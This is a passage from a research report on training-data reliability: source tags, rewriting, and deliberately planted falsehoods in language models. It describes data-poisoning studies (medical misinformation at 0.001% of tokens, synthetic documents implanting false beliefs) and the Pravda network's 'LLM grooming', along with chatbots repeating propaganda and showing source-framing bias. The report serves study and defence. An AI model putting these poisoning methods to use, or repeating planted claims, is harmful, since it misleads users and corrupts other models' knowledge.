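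When the researchers replaced each address with its own random string, the average was still 56.7. A random string shows which documents come from the same site, but not what kind of site it is. Topic labels written by a language model worked about as well (56.6), while the ending of the address alone, such as "org", gave 56.2. So the tags seem to help mainly by grouping related documents. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may then learn to prioritise useful groups, or may just organise the text better without any information about which groups are good. Only the first would make the model more likely to favour accurate sources.

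The results also suggest a problem for source ratings, which cover few websites. Keeping only the most common addresses and replacing the rest with "unknown" removed part of the gain, even though the named sites supplied 65% of the text. A corpus tagged with existing credibility ratings would have far more unknowns.

### Addresses, quality scores and topics compared

A truth label would be more like a quality score than a URL, since it would put many websites into the same class. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared these kinds of tag directly in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, an educational web corpus. They tagged 90% of the documents and spread the untagged ones throughout training. The tag was the page's full URL, its educational score rounded to 3, 4 or 5, or one of 576 combinations of topic and format.

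Only the address helped. With five solved examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the final score of ordinary training. Without examples, it scored only slightly higher than the ordinary model (46.9 against 46.7). This may be because a longer prompt gives the model more evidence about the kind of source it should continue. Adding the educational score to the address removed the gain. The team could not reproduce MeCo's improvement, possibly because they used a different corpus, model and tests.

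A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025), used the same set-up with more detailed labels and changed some of these findings. It gave the educational score as a two-digit number and had a language model describe each page's topic and format in free text instead of choosing from a list. The table shows the average over nine benchmarks, with five examples in the prompt.

| Tag before the document | Average score |
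|---|---|
| None | 46.7 |
| Full address | 47.7 |
| Educational score, three levels | 46.6 |
| Educational score, two digits | 47.3 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 |
| Topic and format, free description | 47.3 |
| Five tokens with no meaning, the same for every document | 47.1 |

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues conclude that a tag has to be detailed to help. If so, a rating from 0 to 100 would be a better choice than a tag with only two or three levels, such as "reliability: low". However, the five meaningless tokens in the last row produced a gain of 0.4 points, most of the 0.6 that the detailed scores produced. The model learned to use these tokens differently for good and bad documents, so it seems to have learned something about quality without a label. The differences are also small, and the untagged result appears to be a single run carried over from the earlier study.

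They also tried putting the tag at the end and including it in the loss, so the model had to predict the label after reading the document. This changed which labels worked. The three-level score now helped (47.1), while the two-digit score hardly did (46.8), perhaps because the model used too much of its capacity to predict the exact number. A truth label in this position would train the model to judge a page but would not affect how it read the page.

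None of these experiments used accuracy labels, and most of their benchmarks test general knowledge and reasoning. The experiments show that a model can use information about a document's origin, but not whether it will learn less from a source that has been wrong before. Two groups have tested this with invented sources.

### Random tags that mark reliable statements

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced each name with a meaningless alias. Short "definitions" stated which person an alias stood for, and each began with one of two tags, both random six-character strings. The table follows one invented alias for each tag through the experiment, with the tags themselves left out.

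| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| Stage one: definition | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
| Stage one: answers to questions | xyz was a queen (fits) | abc lived in the UK (doesn't fit) |
| Stage two: definition only | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Test | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

In stage one, the model trained on definitions and question-answer pairs. The answers always agreed with definitions tagged reliable and never with those tagged unreliable. In stage two, it trained on definitions of new aliases, with no questions that could confirm or contradict them. Answers on the test then counted as correct if they matched the new definition, whichever tag the definition had.

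The model gave more correct answers about aliases defined under the reliable tag. Since the tags were random and the aliases in stage two were new, the difference could only come from what the model had learned about the tags in stage one. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs with different aliases and tags, and it was larger when the researchers just asked which name an alias stood for.

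The tag reduced the influence of unreliable statements but did not eliminate it. In stage one, the model did slightly worse on aliases with a false definition than on aliases with no definition, even though other training text contradicted all the false definitions.

The researchers then made the tags imperfect. Tags that were each right half the time had no effect. The effect grew with the gap in reliability, and at 95% the model relied on the tag more than on the evidence. It absorbed false definitions from the mostly reliable source more than true ones from the mostly unreliable source. One would expect a good source rating to work this way on average, but it means that a trusted source's rare mistakes do the most damage.

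Contrary to the simple account, definitions with a third tag, which the model had never seen before stage two, did better than those with the reliable tag in the test that asked for names. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this. When they trained on the data from both stages together, definitions with the reliable tag did better.

They propose a partial explanation for the main effect. Each training example pushes the model's parameters in a particular direction, called its gradient. After stage one, the gradient of a definition with the reliable tag was more closely aligned with the gradient of the matching questions and answers. Learning such a definition therefore also improved the answers, while learning one with the unreliable tag helped less. The model does not seem to retrieve the tag when it answers, since a simple classifier applied to its internal activations could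 not identify which tag an alias had been defined with.

The effect appeared only in models with about a billion parameters or more and grew with model size. It depended on word order, and in the test that asked for names it vanished unless the person's name came last in the definition. It also weakened as the batch size (the number of examples processed before each update) increased, and almost disappeared when each batch contained nearly the whole dataset. Pretraining also uses large batches, although each is a tiny part of the corpus. LLaMA2-7B and other models gave similar results, so the effect is probably not specific to Pythia, but all the data were artificial.

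### Two invented news sources

In a second experiment, *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, a much larger model of an older generation with 175 billion parameters, on descriptions of 60 fictitious chatbots. Two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, described each chatbot differently. One might report that it answered in German and the other that it gave the opposite of any adjective. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included unsourced descriptions that agreed with one outlet or the other. The researchers varied how often these descriptions agreed with TechNews, then asked the model what the remaining 20 chatbots did.

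| Share of unattributed descriptions that matched TechNews | Share of the model's answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model mostly repeated the more reliable outlet's description, and did so more often than the outlet had been right. When TechNews was right 75% of the time, 92% of the model's answers matched it. The last row should be close to 50%, so the model may also have had a slight preference for TechNews that did not come from the evidence.

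The test measured only whether the model could recall what a chatbot did. Berglund and colleagues also tried the harder task of getting the model to behave like the chatbot, but the early results were inconclusive. Connecting a source with its track record was also much easier than it would be on the web, because the sources disagreed about every chatbot and the training text was short and uniform.

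### Later tests with source labels

In the experiment with invented newspapers described earlier, LLaMA2-7B similarly came to favour the newspapers whose facts other biographies supported. Li, Cao and colleagues also ran a version in which all the biographies cited different volumes of the same newspaper, with volumes below 1,000 in one group and higher ones in the other. The model again came to favour the better-supported group, so a tag can be a number on a scale instead of a fixed name. In the original version, the preference grew over about ten passes through the data. Pretraining may show a model most pages only once or a few times, but it would also include far more examples of each source.

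A test on a newer model was less encouraging. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents supporting a false claim, then asked questions to find out whether the model treated the claim as true. It made no clear difference whether the documents attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect of the training somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so the reason is uncertain.

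They then put a notice at the top of every document that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version listed which details were false. The notices reduced the model's acceptance of absurd claims, such as a false law of gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Yet when the researchers showed the model the documents with their notices and asked whether they were trustworthy, it identified them as false.

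The apparent conflict with the experiments on random tags and invented outlets probably comes from a difference in training data. In those experiments, other text confirmed one source and contradicted the other, so the model could learn what each tag predicted. Here, nearly all the text on the subject supported the false claim, and nothing in the fine-tuning data showed that claims under the notice were usually wrong. Most likely, a model learns what a tag means from how well the tag predicts other text, and a plain statement such as "this is false" has little effect unless the rest of the corpus supports it. A pretraining corpus would provide some of that support, since low-rated sites often disagree with other pages, but where most pages repeat a myth, the corpus would support the myth instead.

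Slocum and colleagues also used a tag for another purpose, beginning each document with a fixed marker that they left out of the loss. A model trained this way was less likely to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations, but still treated it as true when the subject arose. So a model that seldom brings up claims from low-rated pages may still have learned them, despite the tags.

### Rewriting the text

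Rewriting can replace false statements that tagging would leave in the corpus. A language model writes a new version of each page, and the model being pretrained learns from it instead of the original or alongside it. The rewriter can paraphrase the page, which should keep every claim the same, or correct it, which should change the false ones. On the health page, a paraphrase would tidy the sentence "Colds come from viruses, and antibiotics shorten them", and a correction would change its second half to say that antibiotics do not help. InfiX AI's pipeline makes such corrections.

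Training on paraphrases of a fact can help a model use it. When Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 identical copies of each chatbot's description, it behaved as described in at most 6% of tests, compared with 2% before training. With 300 different wordings, the figure was 17%. These tests did not include conflicting sources. Slocum and colleagues varied the number of different prompts used to generate their 40,000 documents. More variety made little difference to the model's answers to direct questions about the claim, but it made the model much more likely to apply the claim in related tasks.

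The claims that Slocum and colleagues used were false, so varied wording has this effect on false claims too. A faithful paraphrase of the antibiotics claim is still wrong, and several different paraphrases could establish it more firmly in the model than several copies would. Paraphrasing can also hide signs of unreliability. If a developer rewrites a careless forum post and an encyclopedia article in the same clear prose, the rewriting removes one of the clues that could have distinguished them.

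Paraphrases and corrections need different checks. A checker can split a paraphrase and its original into claims and confirm that the paraphrase adds nothing and leaves nothing out, paying particular attention to names, dates, quantities and words such as "not". This takes no outside evidence, because the paraphrase only has to match the original. A correction is meant to differ from the original, so a checker has to find evidence for each changed claim, which is as difficult as any other claim checking. Comparing the two versions still shows whether the rewriter changed anything it had no reason to change.

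A developer can also remove incorrect claims without correcting them. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a procedure for fine-tuning data that filters incorrect claims out of documents written by people or by a model, then merges the remaining claims into new documents. For the health page, this would keep the statement about viruses and drop the one about antibiotics. The rewriter would not need to know the correct claim, but readers of the new page would not learn that antibiotics don't help.

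Even a good rewriter can make a mostly accurate corpus worse. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 claims are false and a rewriter corrects 30 of them. If it also spoils 30 of the 950 true claims, or about 3%, the number of false claims stays the same. In general, rewriting reduces the share of false claims only if

f × c > (1 − f) × e,

where f is the share of claims that are false, c is the share of false claims that the rewriter corrects, and e is the share of true claims that it spoils. If only 1% of claims are false and the rewriter still corrects 60% of those, it can afford to spoil no more than about 0.6% of the true ones. So rewriting has most to offer on poor pages, and a developer who applies it to good ones takes a greater risk for a smaller gain.

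A rewriter also tends to make the same error wherever a subject comes up. Suppose 700 pages give the correct date of a battle and 300 give various wrong ones. A model trained on them would usually give the correct date. If the rewriter has learned one of the wrong dates and changes all 1,000 pages to match, the correct date disappears from the corpus. The pages would still come from different websites and use different words, so deduplication would not remove them, and anyone who later counted sources would find 1,000 in agreement. This risk grows with the share of the corpus that a single model rewrites, and would be greatest in a project such as xAI's plan to rewrite human knowledge, which a later section discusses.

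Training on the original alongside each corrected page would preserve the evidence, but it would also keep the old errors in the training data. A developer could also save a record, outside the training text, of every changed claim and the evidence for the change. If the rewriter turned out to be wrong about the battle, the developer could find the affected pages and restore them before training the next model.

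## False claims planted or repeated on purpose

Many false statements on the web are honest mistakes, but governments and other groups also publish falsehoods deliberately. Some now do so hoping to change what chatbots say. These falsehoods can enter a chatbot's answers through its training data or through documents it retrieves.

A planted page can affect a model through training only if it gets past deduplication and filtering, and it then competes with everything else in the corpus on the same subject. Its effect appears when a developer releases a model trained on that corpus, and deleting the page from the web afterwards doesn't change the model. When an assistant searches the web to answer a question, the page only has to rank well in that search, where it competes with a handful of other results. It can affect answers from the time a search engine lists it until the search engine drops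 it. So an assistant trained on a perfectly clean corpus could still repeat falsehoods it finds in a search.

### A small dose of medical misinformation

Alber and colleagues, who built the knowledge-graph screen for medical answers, first measured how much misinformation it takes to make a model more harmful. They used The Pile, a public training corpus in which, according to TechSpot, their test topics appeared in about 4.5% of documents. They replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of three topics with false medical text written by GPT-3.5. Models trained on the altered corpus produced more misinformation about that topic and gave more harmful answers on medical subjects the planted text did not cover. The mixture formula would not predict this spread because it treats each question separately, while real models carry patterns from one question to another.

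The team then tried smaller amounts of misinformation. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8% increase in harmful content. The planted text consisted of about 2,000 articles of some 500 tokens each. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers at this level contained incorrect information.

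The 4.8% could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If it is relative, a model that used to give 100 harmful answers would now give about 105. If it is in percentage points, a rise from about 2% of answers to about 7% would more than triple the number of harmful answers. The 7% also needs to be compared with the rate for a model trained on unaltered text, which also gets some medical questions wrong.

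It is also unclear how many articles would produce the same effect in a larger corpus. Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is 59 times as large as the 100 billion tokens in this experiment. The same effect would take about 118,000 articles if it depends on their share of the corpus, but 2,000 might still be enough if it depends on their number.

Standard tests did not reveal the damage. Artsi and colleagues, who summarise the experiment, report that the altered models did as well as others on common medical benchmarks. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports independent experiments in which training on poisoned data also barely changed scores on such benchmarks.

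A general test can miss the effect of false claims planted about one subject. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, five of them about vaccines, and the planted text makes the model fail all five. Its score drops by half a percentage point, while the standard error of a score on 1,000 questions is about 1.5 points. To notice the change, a developer would have to ask many questions about vaccines, which means guessing in advance what somebody might have targeted.

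### A claim's share of its own subject

A dose of 0.001% sounds negligible because it is a share of the whole corpus, most of which is about other things. In the mixture formula, only text that matches a question affects the answer. If planted text makes up a share d of the corpus, and all text on its subject makes up a share t, the planted share of that subject is d/t. The table shows d/t for a dose of 0.001%.

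| Share of the corpus on the subject | Planted share of the text on that subject |
|---|---|
| 4.5% | 0.02% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% | 10% |
| 0.002% | 50% |

The first row uses the share of documents that mention any of Alber and colleagues' topics, which is far too broad a comparison for a claim about vaccines. In the last row, a model that matched the frequencies in its corpus would give the false claim a probability of about one half. A little more planted text would make the claim the most likely answer, and greedy decoding would then return it every time.

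Even on a widely covered subject such as vaccines, the people who spread a new rumour may write nearly all the text that answers a question about it, because most pages on the subject don't discuss that rumour. Well-known facts have some protection because many pages state them. Facts about a little-known politician or a minor local event have much less.

### State media in training data

Governments that control the press can supply a large share of the text on a subject, even when they aren't trying to influence language models. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (Nature, 2026), traces how this text affects models through six studies, most of them about China.

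Researchers searched CulturaX, a public multilingual corpus, for documents that shared five-word sequences with news the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the corpus. That is roughly 41 times the figure for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%, about 15 times the overall share.

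Commercial developers don't publish their training data, so the team tested whether the developers' models had memorised phrases from state media. They gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase and checked whether it produced the second half. Models did so 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as for phrases from ordinary web pages. When members of the team repeated the test on newer models, the rates were substantially higher. These completions are good evidence that the phrases were in the training data, though the phrases could have come from other pages that quoted state media.

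To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team gave Llama 2 13B, an open model, additional pretraining on state media and compared its answers with those of the original. After only 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with Chinese prompts (50% would mean no difference). The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. Training last on a single kind of text probably has more influence than scattering the same text through a huge corpus, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect in commercial models than for its size.

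Researchers asked commercial models the same questions about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese and in English, and nine people rated the answers without knowing which language each had come from. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. The pattern also appeared with real users' questions and with questions about Russia and North Korea. Across 37 countries where one language dominates, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English when the country's press was less free. Where the press was very free, there was little difference between the two.

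The comparison between countries is a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge, and several causes could produce it. A government that controls the press adds favourable text and prevents critical text from being written, and either would shift the balance of text in the government's favour. Ordinary writers in the two languages may hold different views. Developers may also train models to answer political questions more cautiously in some languages. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* found that models' judgements of political figures vary with both the language of the prompt and the developer's region, and describes these influences as difficult to separate. The Llama 2 experiment makes training data a credible cause, but it can't show how much the data contributes to the difference in commercial models.

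The language of a question can also affect a model's answers in ways its origin wouldn't suggest. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested four open models, a base model and three versions of it adapted for different communities, on ten disputed claims about Ukraine. When they asked in Russian, the version adapted for Ukrainian users resisted Russian disinformation least, and the version adapted for Russian speakers rejected it most strongly. They conclude that the make-up of the corpus, the languages it covers and the form of the question matter more than where a model was adapted.

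The China study measured how favourable answers were, not whether they were false. An article that praises a new railway and leaves out its cost may contain only true statements, so fact-check labels would do little to reduce this kind of influence. A source rating could at least flag the publisher.

### The Pravda network and gaps in coverage

The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to plant text for language models. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024 as a coordinated group of more than 190 websites that spread pro-Russian propaganda across Europe. Bergmanis and colleagues, who put its domains on TildeOpen's blocklist, cite a count of more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the sites as collecting material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers; they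 write little themselves.

In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers. The group called this "LLM grooming". A month later NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

Leaked documents have since strengthened the evidence that some Russian organisations intend to do this. According to InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, 73 documents from the Russian company Social Design Agency describe plans for websites meant to influence search engines and chatbots. One plan for Germany involved about 200,000 pages. At least three Wikipedia-style sites went online before the hosting company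 blocked them. The documents concern a different organisation from the Pravda network, and a plan to influence chatbots doesn't show that any chatbot's answers changed.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticize NewsGuard's 33% figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They object that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, chose obscure ones designed to get around safety filters, and counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. In April 2025 they ran their own test, putting 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, with four runs of each. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, four of them in support of a false claim.

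They also compared types of question to find out why the citations appeared.

| Type of question | Questions | Answers | Answers citing Pravda sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Specific details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, it should have produced citations for all three types. They think most of the citations come instead from data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search returns whatever exists. They recommend better coverage of neglected subjects and warn that exaggerating the threat gives the Kremlin publicity.

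Their evidence for data voids is good, but it does not rule out deliberate planting. A propagandist trying to influence chatbots would do best to write about subjects that nobody else covers, which would produce the same pattern as in the table. An article in Lawfare describes how planting and data voids work together: once a story has spread through enough fringe sites, a system that summarises the web finds the story and little else. Alyukov and colleagues accept that somebody can create a data void artificially. The test also counted links from live searches, so it reveals very little about how Pravda's articles have affected training data. It had 13 questions, so adding or removing one could noticeably change the results.

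*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) reports on 300 answers about the war in Ukraine that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, collected from four chatbots in five languages. About 18% of the answers cited a source owned by or tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. Established outlets such as RT and Sputnik were a bigger problem than the network that had caused the alarm.

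The wording of the question made more difference than its language. Chatbots cited Russian state sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% of answers to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view, and 24% of answers to requests for material supporting such a view. Part of this difference is hard to avoid, because a person who asks for examples of a Russian claim will often get Russian sources. An answer can also cite a source without endorsing it.

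Reposting can get such material past a blocklist. The European Union has banned RT, but ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes from an Azerbaijani website that had copied it. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders found chatbots still serving such material in September.

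### Repeated claims in retrieved documents

Retrieval gives a model several documents at once, so the model may favor a claim that appears in more of them, even if the claim's sources are poor. Schuster, Gautam and Markert's experiment on source preferences, mentioned earlier, separated the effect of a credible source from the effect of repetition.

Schuster and colleagues used invented people, organisations and products to prevent the 13 open models from relying on knowledge from training. Each of 7,440 test cases gave a model two tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and asked which value was correct. The researchers first measured the model's probability for each answer without naming any source, then attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how much the probabilities changed. Using tables removed differences in writing style, and showing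 them in both orders cancelled any tendency to choose the first.

All 13 models gave more weight to a table with a named source than to one without. Eleven ranked both government agencies and newspapers above ordinary people and social media users. Models also gave more weight to newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, though circulation and follower counts are weak guides to accuracy.

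The researchers then set a government agency against social media in three ways:

| What the prompt contained in favour of the social media claim | Average change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two different users | 33.9 |
| Two copies of the table, both from the same user | 30.0 |
| One copy of the table, naming two users | 6.2 |

The models' preference for the government agency reversed in both settings where the text appeared twice, but not where it appeared once and named two users. So the models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources behind it. By the formula for correlated errors, two perfect copies count as one source, so the second copy should have changed nothing. Two users might be independent witnesses, but their agreement had little effect when the text appeared only once.

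Since instructions in the prompt usually failed to restore the original ranking, the researchers fine-tuned one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when government and social media sources conflicted. The fine-tuning used only newspapers and ordinary people as sources, so its effect carried over to kinds of source the model had not been trained on.

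A developer could also delete duplicates before the model reads them. That would solve the problem in this experiment, where the copies were identical, but the Pravda network and its imitators can publish one story in many versions. The experiment also made the models choose between two equally plausible answers without reasoning first. On a real question, a model can compare the claim with what it learned in training, so repetition should have less effect on well-known facts than on obscure ones.

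A preference for certain sources can also do harm, because a source label can change a model's judgment of a claim for reasons unrelated to the evidence. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) measured four models' agreement with 4,800 statements, varying only the description of the author. Attributing a statement to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four. The drop was largest for DeepSeek's model, also Chinese, at about 6% overall and 24% on international politics. That model's agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0%, because it predicted that a Chinese author would hold a different view.

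### How current chatbots perform

Commercial assistants have more safeguards than the open models in these experiments, and they have done fairly well in recent tests. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

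On average, the chatbots debunked the false story roughly three quarters of the time. For example, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine after Russia shelled a historic monastery there. When the researchers asked the chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, all six pointed out that the question's premise was false.

NPR counted an answer as successful only if it corrected the story at the start, analysed it accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a false report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France because it presented the report as genuine and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that no government had confirmed it. Such mixed answers are less harmful than answers that simply repeat the story, but NPR counted both as failures.

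The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots. Google's debunked most of the false stories, Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. The summaries failed to challenge a story more often than ordinary search results did, while the chatbots failed less often. The scoring favored ordinary results because a page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, even though a reader might click on a bad link when a good one was available.

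Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. The first objection is fair, because a test made up of propaganda stories doesn't measure how often ordinary users encounter them. The test was also only in English, and the state-media study suggests that results in other languages could be worse.

NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard blames web search, which lets chatbots answer questions about recent events but exposes them to unreliable pages.

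The headline leaves out half of that change. In 2024 the chatbots answered 69% of the questions and gave false answers to 18%, so 26% of their answers were false. That rate rose to 35% in 2025, a clear increase but far from a doubling. If the remaining answers all corrected the false claim, the share of questions answered correctly rose too, from 51% to 65%. Whether the 2025 chatbots were worse depends on how much more harm a false answer does than a refusal.

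NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026. The drop from 35% in an earlier audit is weak evidence of improvement. The January audit used only ten false claims, so the rate would change by ten points if every chatbot repeated a particular claim instead of none. The two audits also covered different sets of chatbots, and the claims change with the news.

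NewsGuard measures how often chatbots repeat false claims, and it sells data meant to prevent this. In one test, it put 30 questions about Russian influence operations to ten chatbots, which repeated the false claims 20% of the time. A system that used NewsGuard's data as a safeguard never repeated them. But that data includes a running list of false claims with a correction for each, and NewsGuard chose the questions. The test shows that a chatbot can use an existing correction, but not how the safeguard would handle a new false claim.

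Another large audit found a rate between these extremes. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), the think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models to questions about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions. About one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, 31% used them without naming their source, and 52% refuted them.

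Estimates of how often chatbots support false claims vary widely. Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of 5%, while NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, which covered false claims in the news generally and not only planted ones, found 35%. The two groups asked different questions and counted different things as failures, which probably explains much of the gap. Chance also affects the results. Alyukov and colleagues found that Gemini's answers to the same question differed in 17% of comparisons on whether they supported the false claim, so an audit that asks each question once could get a noticeably different result the next day.

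### Published corrections

If planted text can influence a model through training or retrieval, corrections should be able to do the same. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation*, a preprint, tests this with 63 fabricated stories from eight influence operations. Four leading models each gave nine answers per story, for a total of 2,268. The models rejected the story in 81% of answers, repeated it in 3%, and left it unclear whether the story was true in the other 16%.

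Models rejected stories 93% of the time when at least one certified fact-checking organisation had debunked them, compared with 76% when no such organisation had checked them. The preprint also reports that models used the specific vocabulary of published corrections that had appeared before their training period ended. This suggests that the corrections influenced the models through the training data, although the preprint describes this part of the analysis as exploratory. NPR attributes a matching finding to Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, and colleagues. It also reports that a working paper by Wack found more inaccurate answers where questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce, which supports the data-void explanation.

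The difference between 93% and 76% may overstate the effect of fact-checks. Fact-checkers tend to choose stories that have spread widely, and newspapers are more likely to cover those too, so the models may have learned from the newspapers instead. The overall rate of 81% also implies that only about 18 or 19 of the 63 stories had a fact-check. Still, the mixture formula would predict some effect from a correction, because one accurate article changes the mix far more when the only other text about a story is 20 planted pages than when a subject has thousands of pages.

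Corrections also seem to help at retrieval. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) asked models to reproduce PolitiFact's verdicts on political claims. Web search improved their accuracy only moderately. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes much larger gains when the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles. Those articles explain the verdicts the models had to predict, so the gains show the value of finding an existing fact-check more than the models' ability to judge new claims.

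The same limit applies to most audits of chatbots. Researchers need to know that a story is false before they can test a chatbot on it, so they usually start from stories that somebody has already investigated. If models do better on debunked stories, as the preprint suggests, these audits probably overestimate how often chatbots reject planted claims that nobody has checked yet.

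## Truth labels after pretraining

A model learns several answers to many questions during pretraining, some true and some false. Post-training can change which of these answers it gives, using far less text than pretraining. Developers can't check every claim in a web corpus, but they can check a good sample of the model's answers.

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used about 4,000 questions in the main stage of training, with four answers to each. Their models wrote roughly 30 to 45 checkable claims per answer, so the checking software had to judge between 500,000 and 730,000 claims. That is about a millionth of the 472 billion claims estimated earlier for Essential AI's corpus.

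People could check a dataset of this kind by hand. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) cites a project in which professional fact-checkers spent about nine minutes on each model-written biography, and checking 505 biographies cost about $2,000. At that rate, the 2,960 biographies in the paper's training set would take about 440 hours and cost about $12,000 to check.

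Ordinary post-training does not replace these labels. In *Factuality of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that human annotators tend to give higher scores to answers they like than to accurate ones.

### Fine-tuning on checked answers

The simplest method is to collect questions, check an answer to each, and continue training the model on the approved answers with the pretraining loss. This can make the model less accurate, even when the approved answers are accurate.

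Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, showed this with simple questions, such as who founded an organisation. They asked PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, each question 170 times with varying prompts and settings, and called a fact "unknown" if the model never got it right. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, all of them true. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and as it learned them it gave more wrong answers to other questions. A straight line fitted the results well:

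test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned. If half the set is unknown, the formula predicts an accuracy of 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned everything.

The damage was worst when the researchers trained the model only on unknown facts until it had memorised them all. It then correctly answered only 55.8% of a set of test questions that the original model had always got right. Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of this damage. The best training set consisted of facts that the original model sometimes got right, rather than facts it always got right.

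The usual explanation is that such training, along with the facts, teaches a model to give confident answers it has no basis for, and that the model then does the same on other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites later work in which newly learned answers also became more probable in unrelated contexts.

Newer models have the same problem. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers and tested it on four sets of factual questions without retrieval. On average, its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2%, and its correct ones fell from 32.1% to 24.8%. As a remedy, they sampled 256 answers from the model for each training question and, if none was right, changed the training answer to "I don't know" before fine-tuning. This cut wrong answers to 33.5%, but correct ones fell further, to 19.9%.

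### Accurate documents against familiar claims

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* extends this work to longer answers. It compares human-written training text with text the model wrote itself, and also compares two ways of filtering out incorrect claims. The subjects were biographies (7,207 people for training and 932 for testing), plots of books and films (2,257 and 301) and medical terms (500 and 100). The human-written text came from Wikipedia, and the model wrote ten passages about each person, plot or term.

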